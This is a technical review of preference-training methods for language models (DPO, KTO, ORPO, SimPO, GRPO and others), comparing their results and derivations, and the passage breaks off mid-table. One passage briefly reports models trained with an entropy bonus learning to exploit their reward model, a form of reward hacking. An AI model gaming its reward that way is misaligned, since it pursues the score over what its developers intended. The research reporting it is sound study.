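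The last row of the table, perhaps the most useful for a developer, shows what happened when the SFT stage used only news summaries. DPO scored 67.8% on Reddit posts, 17.4 points lower than with no SFT, and KTO scored 13.9 points lower than with no SFT. Whether SFT helps therefore depends on whether it teaches responses like those in the preference data.

Karouzos and colleagues confirmed this with another run, in which they trained Llama on news summaries, then on Reddit summaries, and then ran DPO on the Reddit preferences. The added training on Reddit summaries raised the score on Reddit from 67.8% to 91.9% and on news from 56.8% to 65.6%. This supports the DPO paper's advice to fine-tune on the chosen responses when the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable.

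The best news summaries came from a run with no preference training. Karouzos and colleagues ran SFT on the smaller Llama using news summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that had already been through post-training. The smaller model then won 83.4% of comparisons on news. With DPO on pairs that preferred the larger model's summary to the original one, it won 78.5%. When good examples in the right domain are available, the preference stage may be the easiest one for a developer to skip.

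These gains came with a loss of variety. On a scale where higher means more varied in meaning, summaries from the model with Reddit SFT scored 0.46, and those from the model that had imitated the larger Llama scored 0.07. About one in ten summaries from the preference-trained version followed a single template that opened with "The article discusses", roughly the same share as in the larger model's own summaries. The AI judge did not penalise this because it was given one summary at a time, and each read well.

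### Helpfulness and safety

Skipping SFT made little difference on question answering. The preferences for this task came from a Reddit forum for engineers, and the second test domain was a cooking forum. Without SFT, Llama trained with DPO won 64.0% of comparisons on engineering and 62.0% on cooking, compared with 60.7% and 61.5% with SFT. Llama trained with KTO also scored about three points higher on engineering without SFT. For OLMo, SFT did not change DPO's engineering score and raised KTO's by less than two points.

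Two features of this test probably reduce the apparent value of SFT. The base models already won more than half of their comparisons against the forum's answers, so they had little to learn about answering. Karouzos and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens, whereas summaries could run to 1,024. The shorter limit makes a model's failure to end its answer much less harmful, because the software cuts the answer off after about a paragraph.

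In the safety test, KTO did much better without SFT. The models were trained on pairs of responses to requests about cybercrime, with the safer response labeled, and then tested on requests about cybercrime and about violence and physical harm. The score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. OLMo with KTO scored 74.5 on cybercrime and 76.5 on violence without SFT, compared with 65.7 and 61.6 when SFT came first. The difference on violence was larger for Llama, which scored 70.5 without SFT and 35.5 with it.

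A likely reason is that SFT trained the model to imitate the safer response in each pair, even if that response was harmful, while KTO also learns from the undesirable examples. ORPO's results fit this explanation, because its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen responses throughout. ORPO scored only 47.0 and 42.7 on OLMo without SFT, and almost the same with SFT.

DPO did not share KTO's advantage. Without SFT it scored 55.2 and 58.1 on OLMo, and with SFT on examples from both domains it scored 82.7 and 65.7. These scores call for caution because a moderation system passes irrelevant or incoherent responses as readily as polite refusals, so a model that has barely learned to answer can look safe. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure whether the unflagged answers were useful.

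A preference stage can also undo what SFT has achieved. After SFT on careful answers from the larger Llama, OLMo scored 99.8 and 95.6. DPO on pairs with those same answers as the preferred responses then reduced the scores to 74.5 and 63.1, while KTO and ORPO kept both above 95. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between responses can overwrite behavior learned in SFT. Likelihood displacement, which turned refusals into compliance in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, could explain this, but no log-probabilities are available to confirm it.

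### What the contrast with GRPO shows

Karouzos and colleagues also tested two methods that train on responses the model generates during training, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike PPO, it doesn't need a separate model to estimate future reward.

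When SFT and the reward model both used Reddit data, Llama trained with GRPO won 62.6% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.8% on news. The gap was 3.8 points, compared with 31.8 points for DPO after the same SFT. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GRPO keeps the model from specialising too much in its training domain.

A model can have a small gap between its Reddit and news scores because it did poorly on Reddit, not because it transferred better. GRPO and DPO transferred about equally well to news, scoring 58.8% and 58.1%, but DPO had a larger gap because it did 27 points better on Reddit. A developer who cares about both domains would choose the DPO model. PPO is an even clearer example. It won 59.7% on news but only 44.3% on Reddit, which was worse than the SFT model it started from.

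In this comparison, GRPO and PPO always started from an SFT model, so it does not test whether they need one. It also does not show that they use safety labels better. With a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs, GRPO on Llama scored 43.9 on cybercrime and 39.5 on violence, while KTO without SFT scored 70.5 on violence.

### A small model and a single GPU

A task with no format to learn is a useful test of whether format is what a DPO-only model lacks. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to detect whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The model chooses between two labels through an added output layer, so it can't ramble or fail to stop. In each preference pair, the correct label is the chosen response and the wrong label is the rejected one.

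| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The order of the rows is weak evidence, because each row is a single run and Feng and Yang picked the best epoch of each. But DPO alone clearly learned the task from the pretrained model.

The experiment's setup largely explains this result. Let $z$ be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's. With only two labels, the model gives the correct one a probability of $\sigma(z)$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is $z$. The SFT loss is then $-\log \sigma(z)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference policy, so it is $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$, which is identical to the SFT loss when $\beta = 1$.

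Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which makes DPO weight the examples differently from SFT. On an undecided example, with $z = 0$, the gradient with respect to $z$ has size 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for SFT. On an example that the model already gets right, with $z = 5$, it is 0.054 for DPO and 0.007 for SFT. Both losses still teach the model to separate the same labels. The result shows that supervised labels work well as pairs, but it is weak evidence about skipping SFT for open-ended answers. Feng and Yang also had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where format does matter, but there they ran DPO after SFT.

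The evidence from Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, is closer to ordinary chat but less precise. Their method, COALA, freezes the language model and trains a small network on its internal features to recognise preferred responses. This network then guides generation. The method can run on one consumer graphics card. They compared COALA with DPO and ORPO on models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, both with and without SFT beforehand.

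In this study, SFT helped in most cases. DPO without SFT often failed to beat a large model trained only with SFT, and it needed an SFT starting point to work well. ORPO was least affected by the starting point, but was also the slowest to train. The ORPO results agree with those of Karouzos and colleagues, but the DPO results differ. The two studies also used different tasks, and a method may need SFT to hold a conversation but not to summarise a Reddit post.

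Feng and Pilanci applied preference methods to Llama-3.1-8B without an SFT stage and printed some sample answers. Asked what glucose does in the body, the DPO model gave a sensible numbered list. It did worse with "After watching the film, I felt", which it was supposed to continue. Instead, it replied as an assistant would, congratulating the user on being moved, and mixed up which of them had seen the film. All the samples have the same length limit, so they can't show whether the model would have stopped by itself.

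SFT does not always cure this. The SFT model explained glucose well but then began to write the student's next question. Its training data consisted of conversations between a tutor and a student, and it had evidently learned to write both parts. SFT teaches a model to stop only if the examples end in the right place and the loss covers the right speaker's turns.

### Values that the preference pairs leave alone

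The same reasoning about shared features applies to the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked these opinions during SFT and later preference training. At many points in training, the researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Its estimates agreed with the researchers' judgement on 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

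SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, which often avoided taking sides. SFT on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

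Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed stances less. With DPO, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that later preference training rarely alters them. "Rarely" is a little strong, because in their own figures SimPO, which has no reference policy, raised support on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca caused on immigration.

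But their explanation for the smaller changes is convincing. The chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback express nearly the same mix of stances, so the comparisons contain little information about which stance to take. When Bhatia and colleagues built synthetic pairs whose two responses did differ in values, preference training changed the models' stances, in ways that varied by algorithm. The values from SFT therefore persist mostly because of the common preference datasets rather than a limit of preference training itself.

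If a developer skips SFT and uses such a dataset, the model will probably keep more of the stances it picked up in pretraining, just as it may keep a base model's tendency to continue writing after the answer is complete. This is still a prediction, because Bhatia and colleagues ran preference training after SFT. A developer can address either problem by using response pairs that differ in the missing behaviour or by teaching that behaviour through examples.

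Teaching it by example is usually easier, and production pipelines still do so. Mistral AI, which made the base model for Zephyr, puts its Ministral 3 instruction models through SFT before preference training. A short SFT stage takes little compute compared with pretraining. It also gives the developer a model whose answers are worth comparing, which matters when preferences are collected on the model's own responses.

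## ORPO and SimPO: merging the supervised loss or dropping the reference

A model learns little from preference pairs about what both responses share, such as where to stop, so it has to learn this from another part of training. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) includes the SFT loss in the preference loss and trains the base model in one stage. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference policy but usually keeps the separate SFT stage.

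### How ORPO extends supervised fine-tuning

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivate *ORPO* with a weakness of SFT, whose loss raises the probability of the chosen response but has no term for the rejected one. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones.

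This rise is partly desirable. Both responses are an assistant's replies to the same prompt, and a model learning to write such replies should assign both a higher probability than a base model does. The experiment shows that SFT alone barely separates the probabilities of the two responses, which is the usual reason for adding a second stage.

ORPO does the separating during SFT by adding a comparison term:

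$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)} \right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If $P$ is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, the odds ratio is 4, and the comparison loss is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. If $P$ is 0.5 for both, the odds ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.69.

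Hong and colleagues interpret odds of 4 as meaning that the model is four times as likely to write the response as not to write it. That would be true if the odds came from the probability of the whole response, but ORPO computes them from a per-token average. The probability of a whole response is so small that its odds are almost equal to it, so the odds ratio differs from a plain probability ratio only because ORPO averages over tokens.

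The difference affects how far training pushes the rejected response down. Suppose both means start at 0.5 and the chosen one rises to 0.67. The rejected mean then has to fall to 0.33 for an odds ratio of 4, but to 0.17 for a probability ratio of 4. Hong and colleagues prefer the milder push because a base model has not yet adapted to the task. When they tried the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, a probability of less than 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

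The gradient of the comparison loss, with $\text{OR}$ for the odds ratio, is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\left[ \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P(y_w \mid x)}{1-P(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P(y_l \mid x)}{1-P(y_l \mid x)} \right].$$

The factor in front acts like DPO's weight. It is 0.5 when the odds are equal and 0.2 when the odds ratio is 4. The denominators amplify the gradient when a response is likely, since $1/(1-P)$ is 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that the amplification occurs when a response is unlikely. For a single token, the amplification exactly offsets the usual weakening of the log-probability's gradient as the probability approaches 1. The comparison term's gradient can therefore stay strong for a response that is already likely, until the factor in front shrinks.

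The weight $\lambda$ determines how the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses change. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with $\lambda = 0.1$, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5 the two likelihoods moved apart, and at 1.0 both fell, so a merged SFT term does not rule out likelihood displacement. The model trained with $\lambda = 1.0$ was worse than the one trained with 0.1 at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better at role play and the humanities.

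### Can the merged loss replace the SFT stage?

The best evidence comes from Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model. Trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, it scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, and 7.32 with a cleaned version of the data. The Zephyr team's DPO-only model had scored 4.76, and their released model, trained with a supervised stage and then DPO, had scored 7.34. ORPO thus nearly matched the released model without using the 200,000 UltraChat dialogues from the supervised stage.

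The SFT term is the likely reason, but ORPO's learning rate was also 16 times that of the DPO-only run. Hong and colleagues report no Mistral model trained by SFT alone on the chosen responses, which would have shown how much the comparison term added. They do report this baseline for the smaller Phi-2, which scored 48.4% on the first AlpacaEval after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. However, they ran ORPO for up to ten epochs and kept the best checkpoint, while they ran SFT for only one. Their two-stage baseline for Llama-2 produced output that nobody could evaluate, which suggests that something was wrong with the baselines.

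A separate SFT stage can still help ORPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports in a footnote that ORPO did better in its chat experiments when it started from an SFT model rather than a base model. Karouzos and colleagues found the reverse for summaries, where the separate SFT stage used the same kind of text as the preference data and so could add little.

The SFT term may preserve skills that the comparisons do not cover, even after a full SFT stage. The table shows accuracy in Meng and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) combines an SFT term with a comparison of log-probabilities and has no reference policy. All the methods in a column started from the same model.

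| Method | SFT term in the loss | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.1 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | no | 21.8 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | no | 22.2 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| CPO | yes | 33.1 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

The pattern has exceptions. RRHF, an older ranking loss that also includes an SFT term, dropped to 4.8 on Mistral-Base, and KTO, which has no SFT term, rose to 38.5. But DPO and SimPO greatly lowered the Llama models' scores, and adding an SFT term is an easy precaution for anyone who needs the model to keep doing arithmetic.

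### SimPO's average log-probability

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen response to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma \big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Because $\beta$ multiplies an average, it is much larger than in DPO, usually 2 to 2.5.

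Dividing by length can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rejected response has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each, and a chosen response has 40 tokens with probability 0.7 each. The rejected response has the higher total log-probability (−6.9 versus −14.3), but the chosen response has the higher average per token (−0.36 versus −0.69). A loss based on totals would have to raise the chosen response's token probabilities to about 0.84 to match the rejected response's total, and training on many such pairs would inflate the probability of long answers in general.

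With $\beta = 2$, the SimPO rewards in this example are −1.39 for the rejected response and −0.71 for the chosen one. The gap is 0.67, which would give a loss of 0.41 without a target margin. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 0.87, and the pair still produces a large gradient even though the chosen response already has the higher reward.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral-Base, removing the target margin in one run and length normalisation in another. The full method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length normalisation. The model trained without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text. Raising the margin kept improving the ranking of new pairs, but beyond some point the answers got worse.

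SimPO argues for dropping the reference because it is not used to generate text. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability. SimPO removes this mismatch by basing its reward on that average. But the probability of sampling a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the average is convenient for comparing texts of different lengths but only loosely describes generation.

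SimPO drops the reference model but still starts from a model that has been through SFT. Meng and colleagues trained their base models with the Zephyr recipe, using SFT on UltraChat and then SimPO on UltraFeedback. Their other starting models had already been tuned by their developers to follow instructions. The trained policy stayed fairly close to its starting point without a penalty, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They also warn that, in principle, a model could reach a low SimPO loss while its output degenerates. The starting weights thus serve some of the reference model's purpose, and these experiments give no reason to think that SimPO would succeed on a base model without SFT.

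### In what sense are these scores rewards?

DPO's implicit reward has an exact meaning, since the trained policy is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. Yang and colleagues say SimPO's score has no such meaning and call it a heuristic. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of the score from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as in contrastive preference learning. A plain log-probability is therefore a reward in the same sense as DPO's, but for a policy optimised with an entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from a reference. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation and the target margin don't follow from this derivation and are practical additions.

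*AlphaDPO* (2024) describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, up to the constant margin $\gamma$. For plain DPO, this holds only when the two responses are equally long. A reference that picks every token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives each one a log-probability of −11.5, so it adds 115 to a response's log-ratio for every ten extra tokens. This contribution cancels between two responses only if they are equally long or the log-ratio is divided by length. SimPO without its margin therefore matches length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference.

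Length normalisation does fit a somewhat unusual objective. If the entropy bonus for each response is itself divided by the response's length, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} + c(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels. The middle term is 0.01 for a 200-token response with $\beta = 2$, so SimPO's score is very nearly a true reward for this objective. However, the objective favours shorter answers. If a prompt had only two possible responses, of 100 and 200 tokens, SimPO would score them equally when their probabilities were 0.618 and 0.382. An ordinary entropy bonus would give two equally good responses a probability of 0.5 each.

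The target margin $\gamma$ is harder to interpret. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal rewards, the formula gives response A a 27% chance of beating B and B a 27% chance of beating A. These probabilities should sum to 100%, so $\gamma$ is part of the training procedure and does not describe how people choose.

ORPO's comparison term has the Bradley-Terry form with the log-odds as the reward. Hong and colleagues do not derive this term from an objective, and the SFT term pulls the policy toward a different optimum. If there are two possible one-token answers and annotators prefer the first 60% of the time, the SFT term is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, and the comparison term is lowest at 0.55. With a small $\lambda$, the model ends up near 0.6, where the log-odds imply that annotators prefer the first answer 69% of the time. The log-odds can still rank responses,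 but their size does not measure how strongly people prefer one to another.

### Does SFT learn a reward too?

SFT raises log-probabilities, so if a log-probability can be a reward, SFT might count as reward learning. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) claims that it does, with a reward of the same form as DPO's. The paper starts from an imitation problem in which the policy should match the distribution $\pi_E$ that produced the example responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, which serves as the reference.

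A standard duality turns the mismatch between two distributions into a search over reward functions. For each candidate reward, the inner problem is to find the best policy under the KL penalty, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO. For one way of measuring the mismatch, called total variation, Wang and colleagues arrive at

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \log Z(x).$$

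This is the one-step version; they work with tokens. Replacing $r$ with DPO's expression, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, cancels the normaliser:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[ \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big].$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, so dropping it leaves the ordinary SFT objective times $\beta$. On this view, a response's total log-ratio to the base model is the part it gained in SFT plus the part it gained in DPO.

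The claim is correct but less informative than it seems because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a policy is always the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, however it was trained. The direction of training is the informative part, since SFT raises the average implicit reward of the examples but, unlike DPO, has no second response to contrast them with.

The derivation also uses total variation incorrectly. It relies on a simple formula that holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, a limit that Wang and colleagues leave out. Without this limit, the measure of mismatch is zero when the policy copies the example distribution exactly and infinite otherwise. The final result still holds as a statement about exact imitation. This also explains why the KL term vanishes, because a penalty cannot change a policy that has to copy the examples exactly.

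Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT lacks the KL penalty that restrains the policy in reinforcement learning, and they propose a lower learning rate as a substitute. This substitute is a heuristic, because a KL penalty changes which policy is best, whereas the learning rate changes only how far the model moves before training stops.

In practice, lowering the SFT learning rate often helped, with the preference stage left unchanged. The rate went from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral 7B. The SFT models improved by at most one point on AlpacaEval 2, but after DPO the length-corrected win rate rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. The Mistral increase is a relative gain of 38%, although the abstract gives 25% as the maximum. SimPO on Llama rose from 23.5% to 28.5%, but SimPO on Mistral fell from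 22.6% to 14.9% on Arena-Hard.

The baselines were public checkpoints from Meng and colleagues, while the new models came from different training code, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference. A missing KL term isn't needed to explain the gains either. Tunstall and colleagues had already found that longer SFT makes later DPO worse, and a lower learning rate is another way to do less SFT. Wang and colleagues' own tests with early checkpoints agree. They judge that SFT had given DPO most of its benefit after 150 steps, which at their batch size is about 19,000 examples, a tenth of the dataset.

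They also tried a single objective, as in ORPO, that combined the SFT and DPO losses with a weight that adjusted itself during training, but none of the settings worked well. Alternating between the two losses also failed, since each return to SFT on UltraChat undid most of the previous round of DPO. The win rate was 13.3% after the third round of DPO and fell to 5.1% after the next round of SFT. ORPO imitates the chosen responses themselves, so both of its terms favor the same answers. The single objective also used UltraFeedback and still failed, which shows that this is not enough and that the form and weight of the comparison term matter.

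### The case for keeping a reference

SimPO's offline success does not carry over to training on fresh samples. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with a reward model and a length-normalised entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the models soon learned to exploit the reward model, whereas training with the KL penalty was stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at a rate 20 times lower. The smallest model trained well at a lower rate, but did equally well without the entropy bonus. These are single runs, but they suggest that the fixed dataset, rather than the loss, keeps SimPO stable.

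*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference but changes which model fills the role. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with the same weight in the gradient because the reference and the policy are the same SFT model. Pre-DPO first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as a "guiding" reference for a new DPO run that starts from the original SFT model and uses the same pairs. A pair now starts with a higher weight if the guide favours the chosen response more strongly than the SFT model does. Suppose the first run raised the log-ratio of chosen to rejected by 40 for one pair and lowered it by 20 for another. With $\beta = 0.05$, the second run starts with weights of 0.88 and 0.27, so it concentrates on pairs that the first run was able to learn.

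The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guided by DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guided by SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The gain probably comes from the course of training, as Pan and colleagues argue. More computation does not explain it, since two epochs of ordinary DPO gave only 11.0% and 35.2% on the two Llama models. A weaker penalty probably doesn't explain it either. In theory, each DPO run multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two runs in a row at $\beta = 0.05$ have the same optimum as one run at 0.025, but Pan and colleagues tuned plain DPO with values of $\beta$ down to 0.005.

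In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study pairs for which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. On these pairs, DPO's gradient can fade before the model being trained gives the chosen response the higher probability, a problem they call premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs and works like DPO on all others. If the rejected response's log-probability is 3 higher than the chosen response's under the reference, and training has reduced the gap to 1, the pair's gradient weight with $\beta = 1$ is 0.73 in HyPO and 0.12 in DPO.

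Yuan and colleagues compare total log-probabilities, so many of the pairs with an unfavourable reference may have a longer chosen response. That may be why about 45% of pairs still had an unfavourable reference when they used a SimPO-trained model as the reference. On pairs where the chosen response is longer, HyPO trains the model to give it a higher total log-probability than the shorter one, which creates the same pressure that SimPO removes by averaging. On Mistral-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 47.9% but its length-corrected rate was only 38.9%, which suggests longer answers, though the other main runs showed no such gap.

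Clipping the reference also eliminates the implicit reward. In HyPO, the reference's contribution depends on which of the two responses the annotator chose, so a response no longer has the same score in every comparison.

The full HyPO method combines clipping with a fixed target margin and a reference already trained with SimPO, much like Pre-DPO's guide. It raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from DPO's 24.3% to 34.7% after SFT on UltraChat, and from 40.9% to 49.5% for the Instruct version. Across both models and both kinds of win rate, the average gain over DPO was 8.9 points with all three changes and 4.7 with clipping alone. Without the better reference, HyPO scored 4.1 points lower, so the choice of reference mattered nearly as much as the new loss. Even with the SimPO-trained reference, training started from the weights of the SFT or Instruct model.

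## A controlled comparison of eight preference losses

Researchers who introduce a preference method usually report that it beats DPO, but they also choose the starting model, the SFT data and the amount of tuning for each competitor, and any of these choices can decide the outcome. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight direct preference methods under nearly equal conditions to see which differences remained. They posted the study in 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

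Results for aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), one of the eight losses, differ between papers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (*ASFT*, 2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported Arena-Hard win rates of 32.5% for ASFT, 31.8% for DPO and 28.4% for ORPO. The benchmark has 500 questions, so ASFT's lead over DPO amounts to three or four answers. In the controlled comparison, which used a model of the same size, ASFT scored lowest of the eight on Arena-Hard.

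### The ASFT loss and its relation to ORPO

ASFT merges SFT into the preference loss and has no reference policy, as in ORPO. With $P$ again standing for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) + \lambda\big[ -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \log(1 - P(y_l \mid x)) \big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a constant weight of 1 and the rejected response's down with a weight of $P/(1-P)$, which is 1 at $P = 0.5$ and 0.25 at $P = 0.2$. The weight on the rejected response therefore shrinks as that response becomes unlikely, much as in Gate-DPO.

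Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's comparison term equals ASFT's bracket plus

$$\log\big[ P(y_w)(1 - P(y_l)) + P(y_l)(1 - P(y_w)) \big].$$

They infer that both terms already contain the SFT loss, $-\log P(y_w)$, so adding it again may be redundant. This is true of ASFT, but in ORPO the extra logarithm cancels the SFT loss. If $P$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for both responses, ORPO's comparison term stays at 0.69. Like the DPO loss, it does not train the model to make both responses more likely.

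### Moving SFT into its own stage

The researchers removed the SFT term from ORPO and ASFT and trained an SFT model first, so that all methods were treated alike. They tested this change on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback alone. The SFT stage used the chosen responses from the preference pairs, so it added no new data. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Preference training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
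|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT with its SFT term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO without the SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT without the SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

A separate SFT stage did not help ORPO as long as the loss kept its SFT term. Dropping that term after the SFT stage raised the score from 13.4% to 24.1%. Continuing to imitate the chosen responses evidently kept the model close to them, and a model that only imitated them scored 6.7%. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they added an SFT term to DPO. Of the weights they tried, from 0.01 to 0.5, 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2. At 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training.

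The one-stage results may be too low. The best weight for the comparison term was 1.0, the largest value in the search, and ORPO's best learning rate from the base model was also the largest tried. A wider search might have narrowed the gap, but closing it would have required a gain of more than nine points.

### A common beta and a common search

ORPO and ASFT also lacked a counterpart to DPO's $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds by $\beta$, which gives the original losses when $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ keeps more of the gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At an odds ratio of 4, ORPO's gradient has a weight of 0.2 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.47 with $\beta = 0.1$, before multiplying by the overall factor of $\beta$.

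Tuning this number raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate from 43.8% to 87.2%. Comparing the published form of ASFT with a tuned DPO on that task would therefore have made ASFT look much less effective than it can be.

The main comparison used Llama 3.2 3B for summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for chat, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B for mathematics. The chat experiments used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training. Each method was tested with at least six values of $\beta$, in most cases with three or four learning rates. The searches were slightly unequal, since SimPO had only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B, while ORPO had 13 values of $\beta$ on Qwen. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

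### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ASFT, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and APO-Zero (a version of anchored preference optimization) are pointwise losses, which treat each response separately and favor a high score for the chosen one and a low score for the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response has a score of 5 and the rejected one 4. With $\beta = 1$, the pairwise loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.31$, the same as for scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The pointwise loss $-\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l)$ is 4.02 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, because it penalises a high score for the rejected response whatever the chosen response's score.

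The table shows each method's best result, in percent. The summary column gives win rates against human-written summaries, the chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the maths columns give average accuracy on six tests.

| Method | Type | Score | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
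| IPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
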